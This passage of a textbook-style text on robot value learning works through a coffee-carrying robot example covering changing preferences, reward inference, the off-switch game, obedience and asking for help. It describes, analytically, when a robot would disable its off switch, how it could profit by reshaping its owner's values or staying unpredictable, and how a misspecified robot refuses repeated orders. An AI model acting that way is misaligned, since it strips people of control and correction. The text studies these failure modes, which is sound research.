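Every method so far treats the coffee owner's weights as fixed and as the only ones that count. Suppose that in March the robot learns them exactly. By June she may have decided her fear for the laptop was exaggerated, or started using a cup with a lid. Her partner, who shares the robot, may never have worried about the laptop.

### How a correct model goes out of date

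Some people want different things from one day to the next. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (2024) describes care facility residents who met a robot on several days. Some had steady preferences, but others didn't. In several cases, residents insisted they had no need to talk to the robot, then wanted it to stay and chat once it was there.

Preferences also develop as people use a robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) gave six blind people three sessions over three weeks with a guide robot in a museum. When visitors blocked the way, participants could press a button that made the robot say "Excuse me, please move", or speak up themselves. At first they explored the robot's functions, partly out of curiosity. Later they increasingly let the robot speak in noisy or crowded places and spoke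 up themselves in quieter ones. A value model based on the first session might have represented curiosity as a preference. Six people are too few to show how common such changes are.

Someone who is still finding out what she likes may try both options, which makes her look indifferent between them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) warns that a robot will infer the wrong preferences if it assumes that she already chooses optimally. But *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that, when a robot models people as learners, they can reveal more about their preferences than people whose behaviour never changes. Their early choices can distinguish between reward functions that would lead to the same settled behaviour.

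### A change of values, a slip or a different situation

Suppose the owner takes the detour on ten mornings and the straight path on ten. She might have taken the straight path by mistake, because circumstances differed, or because she stopped caring about the laptop halfway through. A robot that uses Bayesian IRL and assumes her values are fixed reaches the same conclusion in all three cases, because it multiplies the same twenty likelihoods and their order doesn't matter. With the two hypotheses from the earlier example and β = 1, it gives odds of about 4,600 to 1 that she is indifferent to the laptop. If it also learns β, its best estimate of β is zero, so it treats her choices as random.

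To tell the explanations apart, the robot has to look at when she made each choice and what else was going on.

| Explanation | When she takes the straight path | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | At scattered times, whatever the circumstances | She corrects the path when the robot repeats it |
| A different situation | Whenever some condition holds, such as a lid on the cup | She returns to the detour when the condition ends |
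| Changed values | From some date onwards, in all circumstances | She keeps to the straight path when the old circumstances return |

If all ten straight paths came after the ten detours, slips would be a poor explanation, because ten slips spread at random over twenty mornings would fall in that order about once in 185,000 times. But she might have bought the lidded cup on the eleventh morning. Handing her an open cup would test this. If she goes back to the detour, her values probably haven't changed, and the robot just lacked a feature for the lid.

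She might also say what happened. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), a paper on software agents, uses a language model to check each comment for signs of a changed preference, such as "now I prefer". Its instructions exclude conditional preferences, such as liking something when tired.

Old evidence slows the robot's learning once values have changed. After 100 detours, the fixed-value robot would need 72 straight paths before it rated indifference as more likely. If it reduced the weight of all past evidence by 10% each morning, it would need only six. But it would also give evidence from 30 mornings ago only 4% of its original weight, even if that evidence was about a rare situation and still applied.

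Simulations outside robotics also show that errors and change have different effects. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026), noisy feedback slowed learning, while an abrupt change in every user's preferences invalidated the statistics the agents had collected. *PEARL* (2026) simulated a change that affected 75% of users over three rounds and then stopped. Every method did much worse at first, but a method that explored more during the change was 3.6 points ahead of a greedy one by round ten. This suggests that a robot should gather more evidence when it suspects a change, though people's preferences may not settle as neatly as the simulated ones did.

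### When the robot can change what she wants

Living with a robot can change someone's preferences. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) argues that a social robot that adapts to its user changes how the user behaves, and that new behaviour can lead to new preferences.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add this possibility to the usual mathematics. A person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects her judgements, including beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the robot's action a can affect both the next state of the world and the next θ:

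T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Suppose the robot carries the cup straight over the laptop every morning without spilling, and after five mornings the owner stops caring about the laptop. Until then, the straight path scores −30 by her weights and the slow detour −16, so the robot falls 70 points behind one that always takes the detour. Once her laptop weight is zero, the straight path scores −12 and the detour still −16, so the robot gains 4 points a morning and is ahead by the 23rd. If each morning is scored by the values she has that morning, a robot that plans this far ahead does best by carrying the cup over the laptop until she stops objecting.

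Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for settings with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the change raises the average reward in the long run, influence becomes the best plan once the robot looks far enough ahead. Making the robot short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem. For example, clickbait earns its reward immediately, and only a system that looks further ahead accounts for the trust it destroys.

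### Whose values should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. The table applies them to the coffee example over 100 mornings, assuming she would have kept caring about the laptop if the robot had done nothing.

| Values that count | The robot's best plan | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hers on each morning | Cross the laptop until she stops minding | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
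| Hers on the last morning | The same | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Hers on the first morning | Take the detour | Holds her to old values after she has changed her mind |
| Those she would have had without the robot | Take the detour | Gives up on helping her to improve them, and can still allow bad influence |
| Hers on each morning, as long as the robot doesn't alter how they develop | Take the detour | May permit little except inaction |
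| Hers this morning, ignoring later ones | Take the detour | Some influence pays off immediately, and the robot can't plan ahead |
| One set that someone has judged to be correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to make that judgement |
| Every set she could come to have, each of which must rate the robot at least as good as inaction | Mostly take the detour | Inaction may be the only plan that passes |

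Counting a person's original values can also lead a robot to change that person, though it looks safe in her case. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps pushing him to write because his original self would have approved.

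The last rule, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, still allows some influence. Suppose that without the robot she would fetch her own coffee, which scores −20 a morning whether or not she cares about the laptop. Five crossings are enough to change her mind, and the robot could cross the laptop on up to 28 of the 100 mornings without leaving the owner who cares about it worse off than if she had no robot.

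We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. If the cup had a sealed lid and her fear were unfounded, the same rewards could describe a robot that helped her overcome it. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own main example, in which a recommender system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. A different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. Their examples are deliberately simple and use no human data, so they show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

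### Influence over repeated encounters

In experiments, robots' influence on people often wears off. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as a change in a person's behaviour that raises the robot's reward. In its experiments, 45 people online and 10 at a driving simulator met an autonomous car 36 times. The car tried to slow them down, for example by merging in front of them, and assumed that they would always react in the same way. This worked at first, but by the end the online participants passed the car more often and the drivers at the simulator got further along the road.

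Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that plan for people to adapt. Eleven people crossed the path of a physical drone 25 times with each of two controllers. One controller used a fixed model of people. The other switched at random between giving way early and late, so that people couldn't work out its goal. The drone spent significantly less time backing away from people when it used the random controller. In a driving simulator, 20 people met each of three cars 60 times. The car that planned for their adaptation continued to slow them down, while a car with a fixed model lost its influence, even when the researchers added random noise to its actions. Participants rated the adaptive car as the hardest to predict.

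Participants earned points by the same rules throughout, so these results concern behaviour and don't show that a robot changed what anyone wanted. They suggest that people resist influence partly by learning to predict the robot, so a robot that gains from influencing people could benefit from staying unpredictable. By contrast, Yuan and colleagues' scouts taught people what they were trying to do.

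### Sixty people against forty

Disagreement causes trouble even if nobody's values change. Suppose 100 people use the same kind of robot arm. Sixty slightly prefer fast motion, and each values it 1 point more than slow motion. The other forty strongly prefer slow motion, and each values it 10 points more than fast motion. Making every arm fast gives the first group a total of 60 points, and making every arm slow gives the second group 400.

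Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer a fast motion by 1 point and the other 40 prefer a slower one by 10 points. If everyone picks the motion they prefer, 60% of the answers favour fast. A reward model trained on the pooled answers with the Bradley-Terry formula rates fast motion higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But the true average difference is (60 × 1 − 40 × 10)/100 = −3.4, so the slower motion is better on average. More answers from the same people would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong ranking.

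Mistakes would help here. If people followed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the first group would choose fast only 73% of the time because they hardly care, while the second would almost never choose it. Only 44% of the answers would then favour fast, so the model would rank slow motion first. If people chose more reliably, with β above about 1.6, the model would again rank fast motion first, as the majority prefers.

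*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model *hidden context*. It can be who answered or the day of the week, so one owner with changing moods can cause the same problem. If she is in a slight hurry on 60 mornings and has a splitting headache on 40, her pooled answers could look just like those of the 100 people.

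They prove that the usual training, given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, ranks options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose the robot also offers a very slow motion. The 60 rank the motions fast, slow, very slow, and the 40 rank them slow, very slow, fast. For each motion, the table adds the shares of people who prefer it to each of its two rivals. These sums rank the motions in the same order as the averages.

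| | Everyone answers honestly | The 60 pretend to prefer very slow to slow |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% + 60% = 120% | 60% + 60% = 120% |
| Slow | 40% + 100% = 140% | 40% + 40% = 80% |
| Very slow | 40% + 0% = 40% | 40% + 60% = 100% |

Adding a motion that is nobody's favourite makes slow motion win, although no one has changed their mind about fast and slow. The 60 can make fast motion win again by lying about the other two. Asking people how strongly they feel would also tempt the 60 to lie, since each could claim a gain of 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when there is hidden context.

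Their own method can at least reveal the problem. Instead of one score per option, the model learns an average μ and a spread σ, and predicts that people prefer A to B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that something the model can't see affects how people judge that option. The researchers summarise this as r², the share of the variation in scores that the model's inputs explain. On human ratings of chatbot answers, r² was 0.89 when raters judged only helpfulness and 0.77 when they judged only harmlessness, but 0.53 when the data mixed the two. A low r² doesn't show whether the cause is disagreement, moods or ordinary mistakes, and the researchers didn't test the method on robots.

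### One model for each group

Few people will give a robot enough feedback for it to learn a value model just for them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, instead sort users into a few groups and learn one reward model per group. They also want fewer policies to validate, because a manufacturer of medical exoskeletons, for example, would have to validate every policy it releases.

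The PREC method first uses everyone's recorded motions, without the labels, to train a network that describes motion. It then assigns each user to the reward model that best fits their "good" and "bad" labels, retrains each model mainly on the labels of the users assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Retraining also gives a small weight to everyone else's labels, which keeps a model stable when it has few users.

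Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users, each of whom labelled 50 or 100 short motions. They measured the average benefit to users, the average for the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. With three or five groups and error-free labels, PREC scored highest on all three measures in every environment. Its advantage largely persisted when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels. Separate models for each user did worse because each had too little data, and a single pooled model did worse because the labels conflicted.

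The scripted users could differ in what they preferred and how strongly, but each label recorded only whether a user scored a motion above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a group, a majority with slight preferences could therefore still outweigh a minority with strong ones, as in the example of the 60 and the 40. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

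Grouping people also helps only if each person can have their own policy. With separate policies, the 60 and the 40 would gain 460 points between them. But a couple who share one robot arm still have to agree on which path it takes when both are in the kitchen. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that earlier work on personalised robots mostly assumed a single user. It proposes *gradual argumentation*, a formal method that gives each argument a strength, then adjusts it based on the arguments that support or attack it. The couple could then see why the robot chose a path, but someone would still have to set the initial weight of each person's argument.

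## What should a robot do while its value model may be wrong?

The couple want coffee this morning, so their robot may have to act before it has finished learning what they value. If it plans with only its best guess of their reward function, it will act on any errors in that guess. If it has a posterior over reward functions, it can also evaluate each path under the others that fit the evidence.

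### Average reward or worst case

In the earlier example with two hypotheses, the owner took the detour once and the straight path once. A robot with β = 1 then assigned a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that she wants to protect the laptop.

| | Detour | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if she wants to protect the laptop (probability 0.30) | −2 | −5 |
| Reward if she is indifferent (probability 0.70) | −3 | −1 |
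| Average reward | −2.7 | −2.2 |
| Worst reward | −3 | −5 |

A robot that maximises the average goes straight over the laptop, and one that avoids the worst case takes the detour. Averaging takes the stakes into account, and would favour the detour if the probability of "protect" rose above 0.4. But Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that averaging gives the same plan as optimising a single reward function, the mean of the posterior. It therefore rates a path that is certain to score −2.2 the same as one that averages −2.2 but might score −5.

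Worst-case planning takes the detour however small the probability of "protect", as long as the robot considers that hypothesis at all. At a probability of 0.01, the detour loses the owner an average of 1.95 points per trip. Worst-case planning can also fail by chance, because most robots check only a sample of reward functions. At a probability of 0.05, a sample of 20 contains no "protect" hypothesis 36% of the time, and the robot then goes straight.

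The worst case also depends on where each reward function puts its zero. Adding 10 to both rewards under "protect" would not change the owner's choices, so her choices can't rule it out. But the worst rewards would then be −3 for the detour and −1 for the straight path, so the cautious robot would cross the laptop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore compare rewards with a reference point, such as the robot's starting state. With that reference, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about everything else. Another option is to compare each path with the best one under the same hypothesis. The detour then loses at most 2 points and the straight path at most 3, even if a constant is added to both rewards under either hypothesis.

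None of this protects the owner if what she wants isn't among the robot's hypotheses. When she wanted the cup kept away from her clothes, she took a wide path that scored −6 under one of the robot's two hypotheses and −4 under the other. A robot that plans for the worst case under those two hypotheses still takes the detour, which keeps the coffee away from the laptop but near her clothes.

### Terrain the designer never considered

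Designers also leave things out when they write a reward function by hand. Suppose an engineer tunes the coffee robot's weights on time and tilt in a laboratory with no laptops, and leaves the laptop weight at zero. A robot that takes this literally concludes that laptops don't matter. *Inverse reward design* instead treats the engineer's weights as evidence about what the engineer wanted, given the environment in which they worked:

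P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights the engineer wrote, w* is the true list, and φ̃ gives the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. β now measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. In the laboratory, the laptop total is zero whatever the robot does, so a true laptop weight of −6 fits the engineer's choice as well as a weight of 0. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. If its samples include −6, the straight path might score −30, and a worst-case planner takes the slow detour, which scores −16.

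Computing this posterior exactly is slow, because the robot would have to work out the behaviour that every other possible w̃ would have produced. The robot can instead approximate the posterior by computing its own behaviour in the training environment under w̃, treating that behaviour as β demonstrations, and running ordinary IRL on them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds, with reward functions that they or a program chose. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the hardest versions, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 noisy numbers describing each square. Robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier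 could mistake lava for the target, which misled the robots that took the reward literally. Inverse reward design had to infer a reward function from behaviour planned on the labels. Because the labels don't depend linearly on the raw numbers, it was harder to find weights that fitted and to work out how uncertain they were.

The robot was also safer when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole path. The whole-path method needs a single sampled reward function that penalises every dangerous kind of terrain. The step-by-step method can use a different sample for each kind, though its plan may be more cautious than any one reward function would justify.

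The main drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would go around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it goes around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected robots to need to ask the designer follow-up questions about what they found.

### Why a robot might accept correction

Caution still leaves the decision with the robot. The owner could decide instead, if the robot lets her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot that wants the best for a person has a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot can go ahead with a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to stop it. Let U be how much better off she is if the plan goes ahead than if the robot stops. Going ahead is worth the average of U. If she always decides correctly, waiting is worth

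E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

because she lets the good plans through and stops the bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose getting her coffee is worth 3 points to the owner. The straight path then has a U of +2 if she doesn't care about the laptop and −2 if she wants to protect it. The table also includes owners who make Boltzmann errors when they decide.

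| What the robot does | Value if it is 70% sure she is indifferent | Value if it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead and prevents her from stopping it | 0.80 | 1.96 |
| Waits, and she always decides correctly | 1.40 | 1.98 |
| Waits, and she decides with β = 1 | 1.16 | 1.74 |
| Waits, and she decides with β = 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.18 |

The robot that is 70% sure should wait for its owner's decision unless she is very unreliable. The robot that is 99% sure gains only 0.02 by waiting for a perfect owner, and with either of the other owners it would rather disable the switch. Disabling it is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying an unaccompanied toddler, who shouldn't be able to switch the car off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person with limited rationality, finding that the robot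 leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The β = 0.2 row shows that uncertainty may not be enough to make the robot do so.

The argument assumes that the robot is trying to maximise the person's reward and treats being stopped as evidence that its plan was bad. It also assumes that her decision depends on what the plan is worth to her, and that the robot can learn this worth only from her decision. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, learn from some other source and then decide for itself. The game also has only one round, while an owner may have to stop her robot many times.

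Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified deferred more but was less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. They recommend accurate uncertainty, but a robot with a wrong model lacks it.

### A robot that overrules her by mistake

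The robot with no feature for its owner's clothes became 99% sure that she didn't care about the laptop. By the calculation above, it has almost no reason to let her stop it, and its confidence comes from the error she would be trying to correct.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in simulation. A person gives orders, and the robot infers her weights from them and then does what it estimates is best. If its model is right and she sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot of this kind does better than one that always obeys, and eventually follows only the orders that are best for her.

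When its value model lacked features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed every order. In the coffee example, the detour scores higher than the wide path under both of the robot's hypotheses (−2 against −6, and −3 against −4). If the owner orders the wide path, no belief about which hypothesis is true would make the robot obey, so it will refuse however often she repeats the order.

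Extra, irrelevant features instead made the robot obey more than it would have with the right model, though it still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. This may have a drawback, since Bobu and colleagues warn that the more a robot's hypotheses can explain, the more easily it will mistake a missing feature for noise.

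Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders even when its model favors another action. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action using those weights. If the robot has the right features, the check should nearly always pass, because some set of weights makes almost any sensible order the best choice. If the check often fails, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of the performance the robot lost when features were missing and reduced performance only slightly when none were. The coffee robot would fail the check on the first wide path. The test depends on a particular way of estimating the weights, and the simulated person's orders followed the Boltzmann model.

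### Asking for help

When the robot gave "protect" a probability of 0.30, its best average reward without asking the owner was −2.2. If it could ask her and get a truthful answer, it would take the right path either way and average −1.3, so it should ask if taking up her time lowers the reward by less than 0.9. At a probability of 0.01, that limit is only 0.03. This rule is sensible when the posterior is accurate, but an overconfident robot will hardly ever ask.

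*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) instead uses past cases to set the threshold for asking. In its method, KnowNo, a language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To set the threshold, the researchers collect several hundred scenarios in which they know the right answer and record the probability the model gave to that answer. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a threshold. The robot keeps every option above it, acts if only one is left, and otherwise asks the person to choose.

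Suppose the owner says, "Put the coffee next to me." The model assigns a probability of 0.55 to her left side and 0.35 to her right, and the cut-off is 0.20. Both options are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which side she means. If the model had assigned 0.90 to the left side, only that option would have passed, and the robot would have put the cup there. A task with several steps counts as one case, scored by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct answer at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

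The robot is guaranteed to succeed, on average, in at least a chosen share of new scenarios if they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A small calibration set could be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues leave a margin. With 400 calibration scenarios, they have to calibrate for an error rate of about 11% to be 99% sure that the actual rate is at most 15%.

KnowNo was tested on two physical robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

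| | Sorting food | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Chose the right plan | 76% | 87% |
| Completed the task | 74% | 76% |
| Completed the task without help | 38% | 51% |
| Trials in which it asked for help | 92% | 67% |

Asking roughly doubled the success rate at sorting, but the robot asked in nearly every trial, and at 58% of steps. These instructions were ambiguous by design, so ordinary requests might need fewer questions. A weaker language model also leads to more questions. With GPT-3.5, the method still met its target for plans in the kitchen task, which the researchers ran without the robot, but it asked 86% of the time. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reduced needless questions while keeping a guarantee of this kind.

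The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses, but the kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and finished only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the scene correctly and that people answer truthfully and accurately. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to teams, so that each robot can detect when it needs help, but still assumes that the robots' skills work.

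The guarantee also counts every failure equally. A robot that brings coffee every morning with a success rate of 85% fails about once a week, and the guarantee doesn't distinguish between putting the cup on the wrong side and spilling the coffee on the keyboard.

### Asking when the robot can't do the task

More recent methods drop the assumption that every plan will work. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot samples ten possible motions and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and judges which ones fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. After calibration, the robot acts if one motion remains and asks a question if several options do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and demonstrate a correction.

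The method also has the model list what the person might have meant before judging the motions. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the list includes the possibility that the person is left-handed, even if all ten motions go to the right. With this method, people had to intervene during 6% of the steps when a physical arm placed cups in bins. The figure was 10% when people watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit, and 16% when the robot asked because several copies of its policy disagreed. A spoken question counts as one step of intervention. The guarantee still depends on the predicted outcomes and their descriptions being accurate.

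In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate on whether the whole task succeeded, so failures of movement count too. Their robot estimates how far its next action is from what an expert would do, and asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run the robot on calibration tasks at many settings. They keep the settings with so few failures that the result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were at the allowed limit, then pick the one at which the robot asks for help least often.

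In a simulator, this met the target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of policy and task type, though the targets were modest, from 35% to 80%. Depending on the policy, the robot asked for help at 21% to 49% of its decision points on average, and at 66% in the hardest combination. For one policy, the average success rate was 72.0% when the robot used the learned estimate to decide when to ask, and 65.5% when it asked equally often at random, so the estimate helped it choose useful moments. The helper was another trained policy, so the results don't account for a person getting tired of answering.

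Both methods learn from the help they receive, which changes how the robot behaves, so the guarantee that came with the old threshold no longer holds. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy recalibrate after training, and Liu and colleagues need new calibration tasks after every update to the robot's memory. This is easy in a simulator, but labelling 400 examples with several steps each took Ren and colleagues about four hours, and no owner will do that every time she corrects the robot by pushing its arm. A robot at home would have to learn in batches or act without a guarantee between calibrations.

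### Limits the robot can't learn away

Some protection shouldn't depend on the value model. Gao and colleagues list constraints, monitoring, recovery and human takeover as ways to manage the consequences of a robot's actions. For a robot arm near people, the basic constraints are a maximum force, a maximum speed and a minimum distance from them. The robot then picks the path with the highest learned reward among those that satisfy these constraints.

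The separation distance follows from how quickly the arm can stop:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + distance the arm travels before it stops

For example, suppose the owner's hand moves at 2 metres per second, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, moving 0.1 metres in that time. To avoid hitting her hand, the arm has to begin reacting when it is 0.9 metres away. A slower arm with the same reaction time that stops within 0.1 seconds and 0.02 metres can let her hand come within 0.42 metres. The calculation doesn't depend on what she values, so an engineer can check it by measuring times and distances.

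A designer could include the same limits in the reward function as large penalties, but the robot could then break them for a large enough gain. If the penalty for breaking the speed limit is 50 points, the robot will break it whenever its model predicts a gain of more than 50, and a robot that searches many paths will find some that its model overrates by that much. Learning could also weaken the penalty. Under Losey and colleagues' rule, a person who pulls the arm towards herself to reach the cup lowers the weight on keeping away from her. A fixed limit doesn't change with feedback, and it protects a visitor who has never given the robot any. An emergency stop that cuts the motors' power likewise works whether or not the robot has an incentive to accept correction.

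These limits don't work in every situation. A separation limit fails if the robot doesn't detect the person, so using a learned detector brings back some of the uncertainty the limit was meant to remove. A feeding robot has to touch the person's mouth, so only the limits on force and speed can apply. Stopping can also be unsafe, because an arm that stops while holding a tilted cup above a keyboard keeps pouring.

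Most of what the coffee owner cares about also falls outside these limits. An arm can move slowly, gently and a metre away from her and still carry her coffee over the laptop. The designer could add a rule against carrying open cups over electronics, but the robot would then need to recognise both reliably. The rule would also be the designer's guess about what owners want, and an owner with a waterproof keyboard might prefer the shorter path.
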